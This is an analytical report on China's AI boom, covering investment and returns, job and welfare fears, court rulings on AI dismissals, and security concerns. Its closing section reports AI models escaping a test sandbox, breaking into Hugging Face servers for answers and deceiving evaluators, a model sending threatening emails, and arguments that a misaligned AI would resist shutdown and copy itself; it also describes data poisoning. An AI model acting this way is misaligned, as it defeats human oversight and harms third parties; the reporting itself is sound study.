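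Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital together, ends up lower. Economists estimate its growth as

growth of output − *a* × growth of capital − (1 − *a*) × growth of hours,

where *a* is capital's share of income. If *a* is 0.4 and the country began with 300 trillion yuan of capital, the unused centres increase its capital by about 0.67 per cent. Output and hours are back where they started, so total factor productivity is about 0.27 per cent lower than in year 0. If customers had instead used the centres to produce an extra 2 trillion yuan in the third year without working longer, output per hour would have risen by 2 per cent.

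China's actual figures are proportionally smaller. *Examining China's AI Financing*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group in September 2026, forecasts that investment in AI infrastructure will rise by 103 per cent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). The increase of about 470 billion yuan equals roughly a third of 1 per cent of China's GDP of some 140 trillion yuan. Part of the money goes abroad to buy equipment, and these imports do not count towards GDP. Goldman Sachs reports that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 per cent of their capital budgets on foreign chips, though the share is falling.

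Exports have contributed more. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that information technology accounted for more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to CTech's *The AI boom is giving China’s economy a powerful new boost* (2026). AI-related exports alone added 1.1 percentage points to nominal growth in the first four months of the year, up from 0.4 in 2025. Predictions in 2025 that AI would bring little short-term growth were therefore wrong. But much of this growth comes from selling hardware for American data centres, so Chinese factories would lose orders if American companies cut their spending, even if AI Plus was going well.

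Within China, equipment makers are also growing faster than the businesses that use AI. According to China Daily, CAICT estimates that the industry's infrastructure segment grew by 59 per cent in 2025 and its applications segment by 22 per cent. The Tencent institute's point still holds, although applications are not stagnating.

### Can the companies earn their money back?

Rhodium Group, which surveyed 13 companies including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the telecom operators and two developers of AI models, expects investment to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Its forecast for 2026 is uncertain because the largest part of the increase comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which publishes no accounts. Press reports of ByteDance's planned spending for 2026 range from about $22.7 billion to $70 billion, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this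 year*. If Rhodium's total includes the higher figure but ByteDance spends the lower one, total investment will grow by about a third instead of doubling.

Rhodium estimates the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models, meaning what regular customers would pay over a year at the current rate, at about $10.7 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *China's AI financing gap* that this is less than 8 per cent of the year's investment and roughly a tenth of the combined figure that OpenAI and Anthropic report.

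Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) rightly adds that the ratio does not directly measure profitability. The ratio leaves out running costs, which would make returns look worse. It also compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that will last for several years, and counts only income from models. Companies also use the same data centres to rent out computing power, choose advertisements and recommend products, and they record that income elsewhere.

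Whether an investment in equipment pays off depends mostly on how fast revenue grows during the equipment's life, which the ratio of first-year revenue to investment does not show. Suppose a company spends 10 billion yuan on equipment that lasts four years and earns 0.8 billion in the first year, a ratio of 8 per cent. If revenue stays at that level, the company earns 3.2 billion in total and loses most of its money. If revenue doubles every year, it earns 0.8 + 1.6 + 3.2 + 6.4 = 12 billion, which covers the equipment and leaves 2 billion towards running costs.

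The revenue estimate also depends on what analysts count. IDC (2026) forecasts about 18.6 billion yuan this year from "model-as-a-service", in which customers pay for model access based on usage. Rhodium's $10.7 billion is about 72 billion yuan, nearly four times as much, presumably because it covers more kinds of income.

Free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investment, is a better measure of the strain. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. That of five large American technology companies also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they can sell far more bonds than Chinese companies, which depend on bank loans and share issues.

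Alibaba's investment rose by 75 per cent in the second quarter while its net profit fell by 75 per cent, and then it raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compares such companies to a runner on an accelerating treadmill. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company can't afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects a shortage of money to restrict Chinese AI more in the long run than a shortage of chips.

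Model revenue is low partly because Chinese developers charge so little. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their models' weights, so a company with its own servers can run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 without paying a licence fee. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) cites the technology chief of the American software company Mozilla as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones for routine tasks. A factory that saves money this way benefits even though the developer earns nothing from it. Cheap models may therefore be a good investment for the country even if they are a poor one for the companies that train them, as long as somebody keeps paying for the training.

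### A booming industry in a weak economy

On 2 August 2026 one of the Party's leading theoretical journals published a commentary on its website acknowledging an obvious "gap in temperature" between the AI boom and China's struggling traditional industries. China Economic Review's *Party journal acknowledges gap between AI boom, olders industries* (2026) relays an account from the *South China Morning Post*. The commentary compared economic statistics to a thermometer and people's experience to the temperature they feel, and added, "Both are real." It said the rapid spread of AI had made the gap more obvious.

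The commentary counts as recognition because the journal did not tell readers that the good statistics proved their experience wrong. But it did not blame AI for the weakness of other industries or call for less investment. First-quarter figures from Deloitte (2026) give an idea of the gap. GDP grew by 5 per cent and industrial profits by 15.5 per cent, while property investment fell by 11.2 per cent.

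Weak consumption also limits the AI boom that officials hope will make up for it. Alibaba and Tencent pay for data centres partly with earnings from online shopping and advertising, and Rhodium warns that slower household spending reduces those earnings. This strengthens Xu Chenggang's argument that AI can't do much for growth until the government revives property and consumption.

### The argument over a bubble

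Xinhua defended the industry on 27 November 2026, after months of falling share prices. It argues that people who warn of a bubble confuse market swings with the industry's long-term path. It also questions whether returns to investors are the right measure of progress, and points to the use of AI in factories, power grids and hospitals. More than 30 per cent of large industrial companies have adopted AI, and Chinese models have been the most used for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a global platform that gives customers access to many models. Xinhua adds that Western governments would not try so hard to contain the industry if it were only a speculative bubble.

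The evidence that AI is widely used is good, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, because investors can pay far more for a very useful technology than its future profits justify. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, yet the internet went on to change the world economy. Western export controls are also little evidence about prices, since a government may fear a technology for military reasons whatever its shares cost. Xinhua reports the industry's size and growth but not its profits or cash flow.

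Falling share prices don't prove there was a bubble. On 25 November the chip designer Biren fell by 24.7 per cent in Hong Kong, and several other chip companies fell sharply. That was the first day of trading after the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a supporter of the city's technology industry. Radar Digital cites an American fund manager who attributed part of the fall to this news and part to a wider decline in Asian AI shares.

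ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that concentrated state capital has produced "bubble-like dynamics" because money arrives faster than the industry can absorb it, but that the government built its solar and electric-vehicle industries the same way. State investors can wait longer for a return than private ones, so a fall in share prices need not end the spending.

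State money may not go where the shortage is worst, however. Rhodium expects state-led investment to concentrate on chips rather than the laboratories that develop the most advanced models. Those laboratories rely heavily on selling shares, so a long market slump could leave them short of money while the government keeps financing chip factories.

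## Fears for jobs, wages and social protection

Many workers could lose their livelihoods if AI succeeds. Some Chinese scholars fear a chain of events in which companies automate tasks, displaced workers find insecure jobs or none, more of the national income goes to the owners of capital, households spend less, and unrest becomes more likely. The evidence for the early steps is much stronger than for the later ones.

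People who advise on AI policy in China have quickly become far more worried about jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports asking about a dozen influential members of this community to rank a list of AI risks in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Jobs rose from sixth out of seven to second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the exercise very unscientific, but the result matches the change in official documents over the same two years.

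### From automation to unrest

Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the best-known Chinese writer on the first steps. He denies that the benefits of new technology automatically trickle down to employment, and Fu reports that he blames the rapid installation of industrial robots for displacing workers. In the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment*, Cai (2026) describes a "reverse Kuznets process". The economist Simon Kuznets studied how workers in developing countries move from less productive industries to more productive ones. Cai sees workers moving in the opposite direction, from automating industries into low-productivity services. A factory worker who becomes a courier, for example, probably has less job security.

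Cai expects AI to affect jobs in two phases. In the first, AI destroys jobs that need less education and skill and creates others that need more, so the speed of training limits how many new jobs people can fill. In the second, AI equals or surpasses people and tends to replace all jobs, and skills no longer protect workers from losing theirs. He thinks the first phase is well under way and that early signs of the second have appeared.

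Nie Huihua of Renmin University argues that AI benefits business owners but not workers. Huang Yiping, who heads Peking University's National School of Development, points to Samsung factories that run with very few people and asks how workers would earn a stable income if such factories spread. Fu quotes both men briefly, without any figures.

A simple model shows when they would be right. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), two Peking University economists, explain it in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of research on AI and inequality. The model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, arranges all the tasks in an economy along a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the newest at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I* and people do the rest, so that

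labour's share of income = *N* − *I*.

Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, which gives workers 60 per cent of income. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, *I* rises to 0.5 and workers' share falls to 50 per cent. If new tasks that only people can do then raise *N* to 1.1, workers' share returns to 60 per cent. Nie and Huang evidently expect automation to advance faster than new work is created.

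Workers' average pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If output per person rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, workers' average income rises from 60 to 66. According to Li and Wang, the economists Autor and Kausik studied the United States and 11 industrialised countries and concluded that more automation could raise average wages there even as labour's share fell. Some workers can still lose their income when the average rises, such as a translator who has lost all her clients.

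Wage earners usually spend more of each extra yuan than company owners do, so a shift of income from wages to profits tends to reduce consumption. If wage earners spend 80 per cent and owners spend 40 per cent, a shift of 5 trillion yuan reduces consumption by 2 trillion. Companies could make up for this by investing more, but China already invests heavily and its leaders want households to buy more. The research that Li and Wang review covers jobs and pay but does not measure this effect on spending.

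Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University who often talks to officials at the NDRC and other ministries, takes the argument furthest. He believes AI will destroy jobs without replacing them, because robots will even build and repair other robots. In *China's AI Strategy*, he contrasts this with the arrival of cars, which put coachmen out of work but created many more jobs for drivers and mechanics. With AI, employment would become a "privilege", and most people would contribute to society mainly by consuming.

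Di predicts "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), in contrast to the distribution according to need that Marx expected in an age of abundance. The groups that most alarm the rulers would get the largest subsidies, so protest would be a sensible way to obtain an income. He gives no data for these predictions, and economists most dispute his claim that few new jobs will emerge. But he has identified a real difficulty for a government that pays people to keep them quiet, since each payment encourages others to make trouble.

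A dispute in Wuhan has provided one small test of how officials react to such anger. In June 2024 a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, just as Baidu was introducing robotaxis in the city. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps. Two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument over drivers' livelihoods became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Several policy insiders told Sheehan independently that the episode made officials take job losses seriously. He also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no record of it.

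### What studies of Chinese workers have found

Research on industrial robots only partly supports Cai. In the studies Li and Wang review, factories that installed robots did not necessarily employ fewer people, because lower costs helped them sell more and expand. Robots replaced routine work but raised the pay of people who solve problems or manage others. Workers with weaker general or job-specific skills, informal workers and women had more trouble adjusting. The economist Lu Ming also said, in a March 2025 discussion published by Geopolitechs, that mechanisation and robots had not caused a fall in employment in China comparable to the one in American manufacturing.

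Early evidence on AI is mildly encouraging. Hu Lianyi and colleagues (2026) combined online job advertisements with patent data for 2015 to 2021, and distinguished between tasks that AI replaces, assists and creates. They estimate that AI added a net total of about 1.137 million jobs between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6 per cent of the new positions on recruitment platforms. However, the data end before ChatGPT's release, and advertisements record hiring but not dismissals.

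The most worrying result concerns freelance office work. Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) examined more than 5 million online advertisements for part-time jobs from July 2022 to June 2023, and used official occupation descriptions to rate how much of each job generative AI could do. They find that ChatGPT, which appeared midway through the period, lowered daily pay by about 19.9 per cent in the most exposed jobs, such as translation, programming, design and writing, mainly because employers wanted fewer workers.

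This is a very large effect for the first few months of a service that OpenAI did not officially offer in China. The Chinese government also lifted its Covid restrictions in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Reopening probably increased demand for waiters and shop assistants more than for translators working at home, so some of the difference may be unrelated to AI. The direction of the result is still plausible, since freelancers have no contract that an employer must honour when demand falls.

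Companies may also be moving work from regular to temporary staff. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when a firm's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of flexible workers in its demand for labour was 1.13 percentage points higher. They attribute this to AI simplifying tasks, so that cheaper temporary workers using AI can replace some full-time employees with low pay and little education. The difference is small, but it is the best Chinese evidence for Cai's fear that people will move into less secure work.

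Some workers have gained, contrary to Nie's claim. Mo Yiqing and colleagues (2026) found that job advertisements asking for AI skills offered about 8 per cent higher pay. Li Lixing and Mo (2025) found that women's wages rose by about 12 per cent relative to men's for each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI. Fang, Lin and Liu also found that AI's spread benefited women's wages, especially in service jobs that involve dealing with people and coordinating work. In their study the gains were concentrated in dynamic regions, so workers elsewhere may see little of them.

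Evidence on how AI affects labour's share of income comes mostly from models. Chen Binkai and colleagues (2026) fitted one to Chinese data and concluded that AI in China currently tends to replace jobs more than it improves them, raising returns to capital and increasing wealth inequality. Other researchers find that AI can weaken employers' power over local labour markets, which would help workers. A fall in labour's share is a reasonable forecast, but economists have not shown that AI has already caused one in China.

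Li and Wang warn that most of these studies measure exposure, or what AI could do in an occupation, rather than whether employers use it. About 20 per cent of firms used AI, according to the 2024 national economic census. Early adopters also tend to be richer and better managed, so they would probably have hired differently from other firms even without AI.

### Youth unemployment and graduates

Youth unemployment is the figure people most often connect with AI. Cheng (2026) reported in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* that the rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9 per cent in August. This equalled the highest level since the National Bureau of Statistics adopted its current method. The rate fell in the next two months, according to figures from Now財經 and 钛媒体.

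| Urban unemployment rate, 2026 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24, excluding students | 18.9% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The bureau attributed the August peak to new graduates looking for work, and the later fall fits that explanation. Overall unemployment averaged 5.2 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as in that period of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment would probably have risen over a year in which AI use spread quickly.

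However, the unemployment rate can understate the damage. A programmer who starts driving for a ride-hailing app still counts as employed, and a migrant who returns to a village is no longer counted in the urban figures. So although an unchanged rate is good evidence against mass unemployment, it can hide a decline in the quality of jobs.

AI could be making it harder for graduates to get a first job without being the main cause. Sheehan points out that young people could not find work after the Covid lockdowns ended because the promised recovery never fully reached ordinary wage earners. China also had a record number of graduates in 2026. In China Daily's *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* (2026), Cai considers the job market's central problem to be a mismatch between vacancies and workers.

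The argument that AI affects beginners in particular comes mainly from abroad. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent relative to other workers, while experienced staff kept their jobs. Junior employees do much of the routine checking and drafting that AI does well, and they learn their profession by doing it. According to Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026), Chinese employers are raising their requirements for junior applicants in exposed occupations.

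Yu Hang and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.62 million matches between Chinese applicants and jobs and found a similar rise in requirements after ChatGPT's release. But Li and Wang list AI's effect on interns, new graduates and junior office staff as a question for future research in China. Nobody can yet say how many of the young unemployed would have jobs without AI.

### Does an ageing country need the robots?

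Supporters of rapid automation answer that China will soon have too few workers. Ji Mo hopes, for this reason, that AI can offset some of the cost of ageing. If the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, output per worker must rise by about 1 per cent a year to keep total output level. Machines that care for the old or do dangerous work would then fill jobs that employers could not find people to do.

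Officials can also point to shortages of skilled people. A Huanqiu commentary encouraging graduates to look for opportunities cites market data showing 3.5 openings for each available AI specialist and 5.2 for each robotics specialist. The government has recognised more than 70 new occupations in recent years, but a new occupation may employ few people. Li and Wang cite government figures showing that 85,000 people work at seven national bases for data labelling, which prepares the examples from which AI learns. By comparison, the government aims to create more than 12 million urban jobs a year.

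The case for automation in China is strong over twenty years but much weaker over the next five. Retirement is shrinking the workforce, but a record number of graduates are joining it, and AI is best at the office work they studied for. Reduced hiring at software companies also doesn't help care homes find the nurses they need.

Population ageing may even increase competition for jobs for a while. Cai notes that the government is gradually raising the retirement age, although people tend to leave the labour force as they get older. More people in their late fifties will therefore need work just as employers ask for digital skills that many of them lack. Singer accepts that rapid AI adoption could help with ageing, but thinks job losses among graduates of good universities would acutely threaten stability.

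### Who is insured against losing a job

The social harm from automation depends a great deal on what happens to people between jobs. China's unemployment insurance is for employees. Under the Social Insurance Law, they can claim benefits only if they and their employer have paid contributions for at least a year and they did not leave voluntarily. Payments last two years at most.

These rules exclude many of the people these fears are about. A graduate who has never had a job has paid no contributions. A delivery rider or ride-hailing driver usually has no employment contract with the platform, so no employer pays in. The freelance translators and designers whose pay fell in Zhang and Jiang's study also have no employer paying in for them.

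Migrant workers from the countryside can join if they have proper contracts, but many work on building sites or in small workshops without one. Household registration (户口) also ties many public services to a person's home town, so a migrant who loses a city job may find it easier to leave than to get help. In an essay that CSIS Interpret translated, Cai calls for reform of this system so that migrants' children can live with their parents, and for stronger welfare and longer compulsory schooling.

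China is less prepared for AI's effects on workers than its technical strength would suggest. Cai cites an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness that ranks China 14th for digital infrastructure but 37th for human capital and labour-market policy.

Officials are trying to bring flexible workers into parts of the social insurance system. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would write rules on the basic rights of platform workers and encourage more of them to join insurance schemes for employees, according to Huanqiu. In October the State Council's general office again encouraged them to join employee pension schemes and promised to expand a trial of insurance against injuries at work. Pensions and injury insurance would help a driver who grows old or has an accident, but they would pay nothing to one whose passengers switch to robotaxis.

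### Employment first, but no welfarism

In a July 2025 *Qiushi* article, Li Tao of Beijing Normal University offered the leadership a cautious way to improve social protection. His "employment-first" (就业优先) strategy would prioritise keeping people in work and improve unemployment insurance and pensions. The phrase is official, and in June 2026 the State Council issued an employment-first plan for 2026 to 2030. Zou (2026) reports in *China to streamline its employment structure* that the plan promises a fairer job market and better matching of people to jobs. The plan also prioritises stabilising employment in labour-intensive industries.

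Xi strongly opposes what he calls welfarism, meaning benefits so generous that people stop working. Sheehan quotes Xi's 2022 warning in *Qiushi* to "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". In a 2021 speech, Xi criticised Latin American countries whose welfare systems had produced "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". Part of his objection is financial, because governments that promise more than they can afford eventually have to disappoint people. Sheehan thinks a harder ideological belief also lies behind it. Fu concludes that Xi will be reluctant to make the social reforms that would soften job losses.

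Li's proposal is fairly easy to reconcile with this objection. Unemployment insurance temporarily pays people who have worked and contributed while they look for another job. In the quoted remarks, Xi criticizes income without work, so he could approve better insurance without changing his mind.

Cai's proposal is harder to reconcile with Xi's view. Cai wants to replace narrowly targeted benefits with universal ones that protect "anyone, at any time", because in his second phase there may be no new job to look for. On 19 June 2026, the Party newspaper *Study Times* printed his call for much broader training and social protection on its front page, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*. The editors evidently consider the subject open for discussion, although the government has not adopted his plan.

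The disagreement is about how much work AI will leave for people. If displaced workers can find new jobs within a year or two, retraining and better insurance may be enough, and Xi's fear of idleness is at least relevant. If they can't, a system that ties benefits to past work would fail those who need it most. One proposal to fund a broader system is a tax on automated services. Sun Haoning and colleagues (2026), whose model Li and Wang summarise, find that combining this tax with payments to households balances efficiency and fairness better than restricting automation or subsidising employment.

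### What the government has done

The first measures were mostly requests for information. After the AI Plus document of August 2025 called for assessments of employment risk, a standards body issued a national standard with guidance for assessing generative AI's effect on jobs. Sheehan notes that the guidance is very general and voluntary for companies. But he adds that Chinese regulators often begin with a vague rule and make it stricter over several years, as they did with labels for AI-generated content.

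*China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) reported that on 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment. The Five-Year Plan followed in March and included a sentence about dealing with AI's effects on jobs. According to a Sina report, in July the labour ministry, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration jointly called for a system to assess those effects and for steering innovation towards fields that create jobs.

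The promised document appeared nine months after the announcement. The State Council's general office signed its opinions on AI and employment on 16 October and published them a week later. Their 18 tasks include three provisions that could affect how fast employers automate:

- Officials should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and promote it first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous.
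- Companies that introduce AI on a large scale should consider a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them to move to other jobs.
- When officials review AI projects in fields with market-access rules, they must assess the risk to employment if the effect could be large.

This goes further than AI Plus, because the government has now told officials that AI should be introduced more slowly in some industries. It has also placed job losses from AI under its existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment. But the opinions only encourage the buffer period and set no minimum notice, penalty or deadline. They also tell the provinces to keep implementing AI Plus "in depth".

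A local leader therefore has a numerical target for AI adoption but only a general instruction to be careful about jobs. Since leaders gain from carrying out central policy quickly, most will probably pursue the target unless layoffs cause visible trouble.

For workers who lose their jobs, the opinions offer career advice, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business. Insured workers are to receive unemployment benefits in full and on time, but the opinions do not extend the benefits to anyone else. The government subsidised more than 11 million courses of training in 2025, and AI skills are the subject of one of five new campaigns in 2026. The value of this training depends on whether employers want the skills, and Cai's first phase suggests that people with little education will find the new jobs hardest to reach.

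Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told *Beijing Daily* that the opinions were meant to prevent a huge short-term shock. He argued that AI's outstanding ability is to replace people, unlike the internet, which connected them. He still advised against exaggerating the danger, because the government can regulate the pace of adoption and tourism and other services are creating jobs. In recent months, state media have also acknowledged the risk while telling people not to panic.

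### Can an employer dismiss someone because of AI?

Arbitrators and judges have given workers firmer protection than the ministries have. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" on which it was based have changed so much that the two sides can't continue it. Companies have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

An arbitrator in Beijing rejected the argument in a case that the city's labour bureau then publicised. According to a Xinhua commentary quoted by Sheehan, the reasoning was that a change of this kind must be unforeseeable and outside both parties' control, like a natural disaster. A company chooses to adopt AI, so it can't pass the risks of that choice on to its staff.

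A court in Hangzhou, home to many technology companies, ruled the same way. The employee, whom the court calls Zhou, joined a technology firm in November 2022 as a quality supervisor at 25,000 yuan a month, according to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can't lay off workers because of AI* (2026). He improved AI systems' answers and filtered out sensitive content until language models could do this themselves. The company offered him a lower position with less pay. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

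Zhou sought more in arbitration and won. The company took the case to a district court in August 2025 and then appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The company lost both times. In an article dated 28 April 2026, which Fortune quotes, the court said that the company had not shown "business downsizing or operational difficulties" and that AI had not made it impossible to continue the contract. The company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, according to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, presumably on top of its original offer.

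The court published the judgment in a set of "typical cases", which show other judges how to handle similar disputes but do not bind them. OPB reports that legal scholars welcomed the ruling as a reassuring sign for workers. It will probably make employers more careful about the reasons they give for dismissals. Many will also find it cheaper to negotiate a departure on generous terms than to lose in court.

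The ruling does not forbid companies to automate jobs or reduce their staff. Employers in real financial difficulty can still dismiss people, and others can stop recruiting and wait for employees to leave. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see such cases as a way to gain time by slowing the transition, and he doubts that the approach would last if companies came under heavy competitive pressure. The ruling also protects only people who already have an employment contract, so it does not help graduates who cannot find a job or freelance translators who lose their clients.

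## Fears for Party rule and for human control of AI

Job losses would probably turn people against the government slowly. China's security officials also worry about faster dangers, such as a faked recording of a leader or an automated attack on a power grid. Some scientists fear instead that AI systems will act against people without being told to, a fear that has more recently appeared in the Party's main theoretical journal.

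The two fears call for different remedies. The first is that an enemy will use an AI that does what its user wants, so the state looks for spies, hackers and rumour-mongers. The Party treats much of this as a matter of political security, its term for the safety of its rule, the political system and official ideology. The second fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. This may not involve an enemy. A perfectly obedient AI would remove the second danger, but it would be a highly effective weapon for anyone who gained control of it.

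### The security minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a signed essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine, as Caixin reported that evening. He listed six risks in the Chinese text:

| Risk | What Chen describes | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
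| Cyberattacks | Models that find software flaws and link them into a complete attack | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted searches for secrets; sensitive data typed into foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users |
| Technological monopoly | Export blacklists, control of industry standards, closed software | Countries with a lead in AI |
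| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability, outdated laws | No single culprit |
| War | AI that gathers intelligence, identifies targets and assists commanders | Rival armed forces |

None of the six risks Chen lists is an AI system turning against the people who run it. Chen comes closest under the fifth risk, remarking that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible.

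He puts political security first, and his argument is mainly about cost. A conventional opinion campaign needs people to write the posts, and censors can often find it by searching for repeated text. A language model can write thousands of different posts, each in the voice of an ordinary citizen, and keep answering replies. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) explains the fear in much the same way, saying that persuasive, varied writing has become so cheap that an adversary can produce it on an industrial scale.

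Chen supports this by citing China's AI market, which had more than 500 million users in June. That figure doesn't measure how often foreigners use AI against the Party, and he describes no particular campaign. China also blocks most large foreign social networks and makes users of domestic ones register their identities, so a foreign operator would find it harder to run a campaign there than in most countries.

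The evidence for Chen's second risk is stronger. He says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark the start of a stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI is used against AI. Breaking into a power company used to take a skilled team to discover a flaw, write a program to exploit it and combine several such steps into a route through the network. Models can now do much of this, so a small group can attempt what only a government could do before.

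One of Chen's examples of espionage risk is OpenClaw, an open-source agent nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾) in China, where many people installed it in the first half of 2026. An agent that answers email and sorts files needs access to them, and an intruder who takes over the agent gets the same access. AI Plus will create many more such openings as it spreads agents.

Unlike the other risks, the fourth comes from being denied AI. Chen complains that some countries cite "national security" to restrict exports and monopolise standards. A country that sets the standards can favour its own companies' designs, and everybody else has to adapt or pay. The security minister's answer is more Chinese research on chips, software and basic principles, which the most enthusiastic promoters of AI also want.

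According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen also wants closer coordination among government departments, stricter security reviews, a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI from research to use. Such a system could catch fake accounts and data leaks inside China. It could do little about a foreign agency that uses its own model to search for flaws in Chinese systems, except prompt operators to repair them sooner. The MSS would probably gain authority from stricter reviews, so Chen has an institutional interest in recommending them.

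Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the Party worries most that AI could weaken its grip on politics. The order of Chen's list supports this, but any security minister, in a democracy or not, would list cyberattacks, espionage and AI in warfare. Chen also tells officials to seize the opportunity and get ahead while guarding against the risks. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presents Chen's essay as a warning from a government that refuses to slow down.

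### Poisoned data and scarce Chinese text

Chen mentions data poisoning only in passing, as something that can magnify social prejudice, but his ministry had devoted a whole warning to it in August 2025. Poisoning means slipping false or harmful material into a model's training data. The ministry cited research in which a model's harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when false text made up just 0.01 per cent of its training data. It also warned that one model's false statements can end up in the training data of the next.

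In a training set of a trillion tokens, one part in ten thousand is 100 million tokens, or several hundred long books. A hostile government could easily produce that much text, especially with AI to write it. Getting it into the training set is harder, because developers remove duplicates, filter out poor sources and don't announce which websites they use.

Gao Wen, the scientist who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, has pointed to a related weakness in the shortage of Chinese text, which he puts at only 1.3 per cent of global training data. A model trained mainly on foreign writing may repeat foreign views of Chinese history or of Taiwan, which the Party would count as ideological harm even if nobody planned it. The shortage also makes poisoning easier. At Gao's ratio, a trillion tokens would contain 13 billion tokens of Chinese, so an attacker could corrupt a thousandth of the Chinese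 text with 13 million tokens, while corrupting a thousandth of the whole set would take a billion.

Gao's figure is better evidence about the worldwide supply of text than about Chinese models, whose developers deliberately collect Chinese material. These developers can also correct a model's political answers after its initial training. Chinese censors are partly responsible for the shortage because they delete text that models could have learned from.

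### Yao and Zeng on machines that act by themselves

Andrew Yao makes the case for the fear of losing human control of AI most clearly in his October 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio. They argue that developers do not know how to make an AI system reliably share their aims. A system with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction, even if it has no hatred of people, because being corrected or switched off would stop it from reaching that aim. If it plans well enough, it can win people's trust, obtain money and copy itself to servers in many countries, after which switching it off may be impossible.

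Yao later saw the test in which a model sent threatening emails as a sign that this was no longer pure theory. Researchers had built the situation to provoke the model, so the test shows what a model may do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. In March 2024, Yao also joined other Chinese and foreign scientists in signing a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

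Zeng Yi raised a long-term worry at the United Nations Security Council in July 2023, saying that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In January 2026, *People's Daily* published an interview in which one of its commentators asked Zeng why superintelligence was attracting attention worldwide.

His other argument, made after an accident in July 2026, is about systems that already exist. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. According to a commentary signed Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website, OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their full capabilities but had not given them direct internet access. The models used a flaw to get online, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to a student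 who climbs out of the examination hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. A United Nations scientific panel later found that the models had deceived their evaluators and tried to hide the cheating.

Zeng told China Central Television that such a system does not mean to hurt anybody. He said models have learned unscrupulous ways of solving hard problems from the many human examples on the internet, and developers have not effectively taught them which methods are unacceptable. He considers this the real risk of AI, and said an agent might break into a private computer simply because the solution to its problem is stored there.

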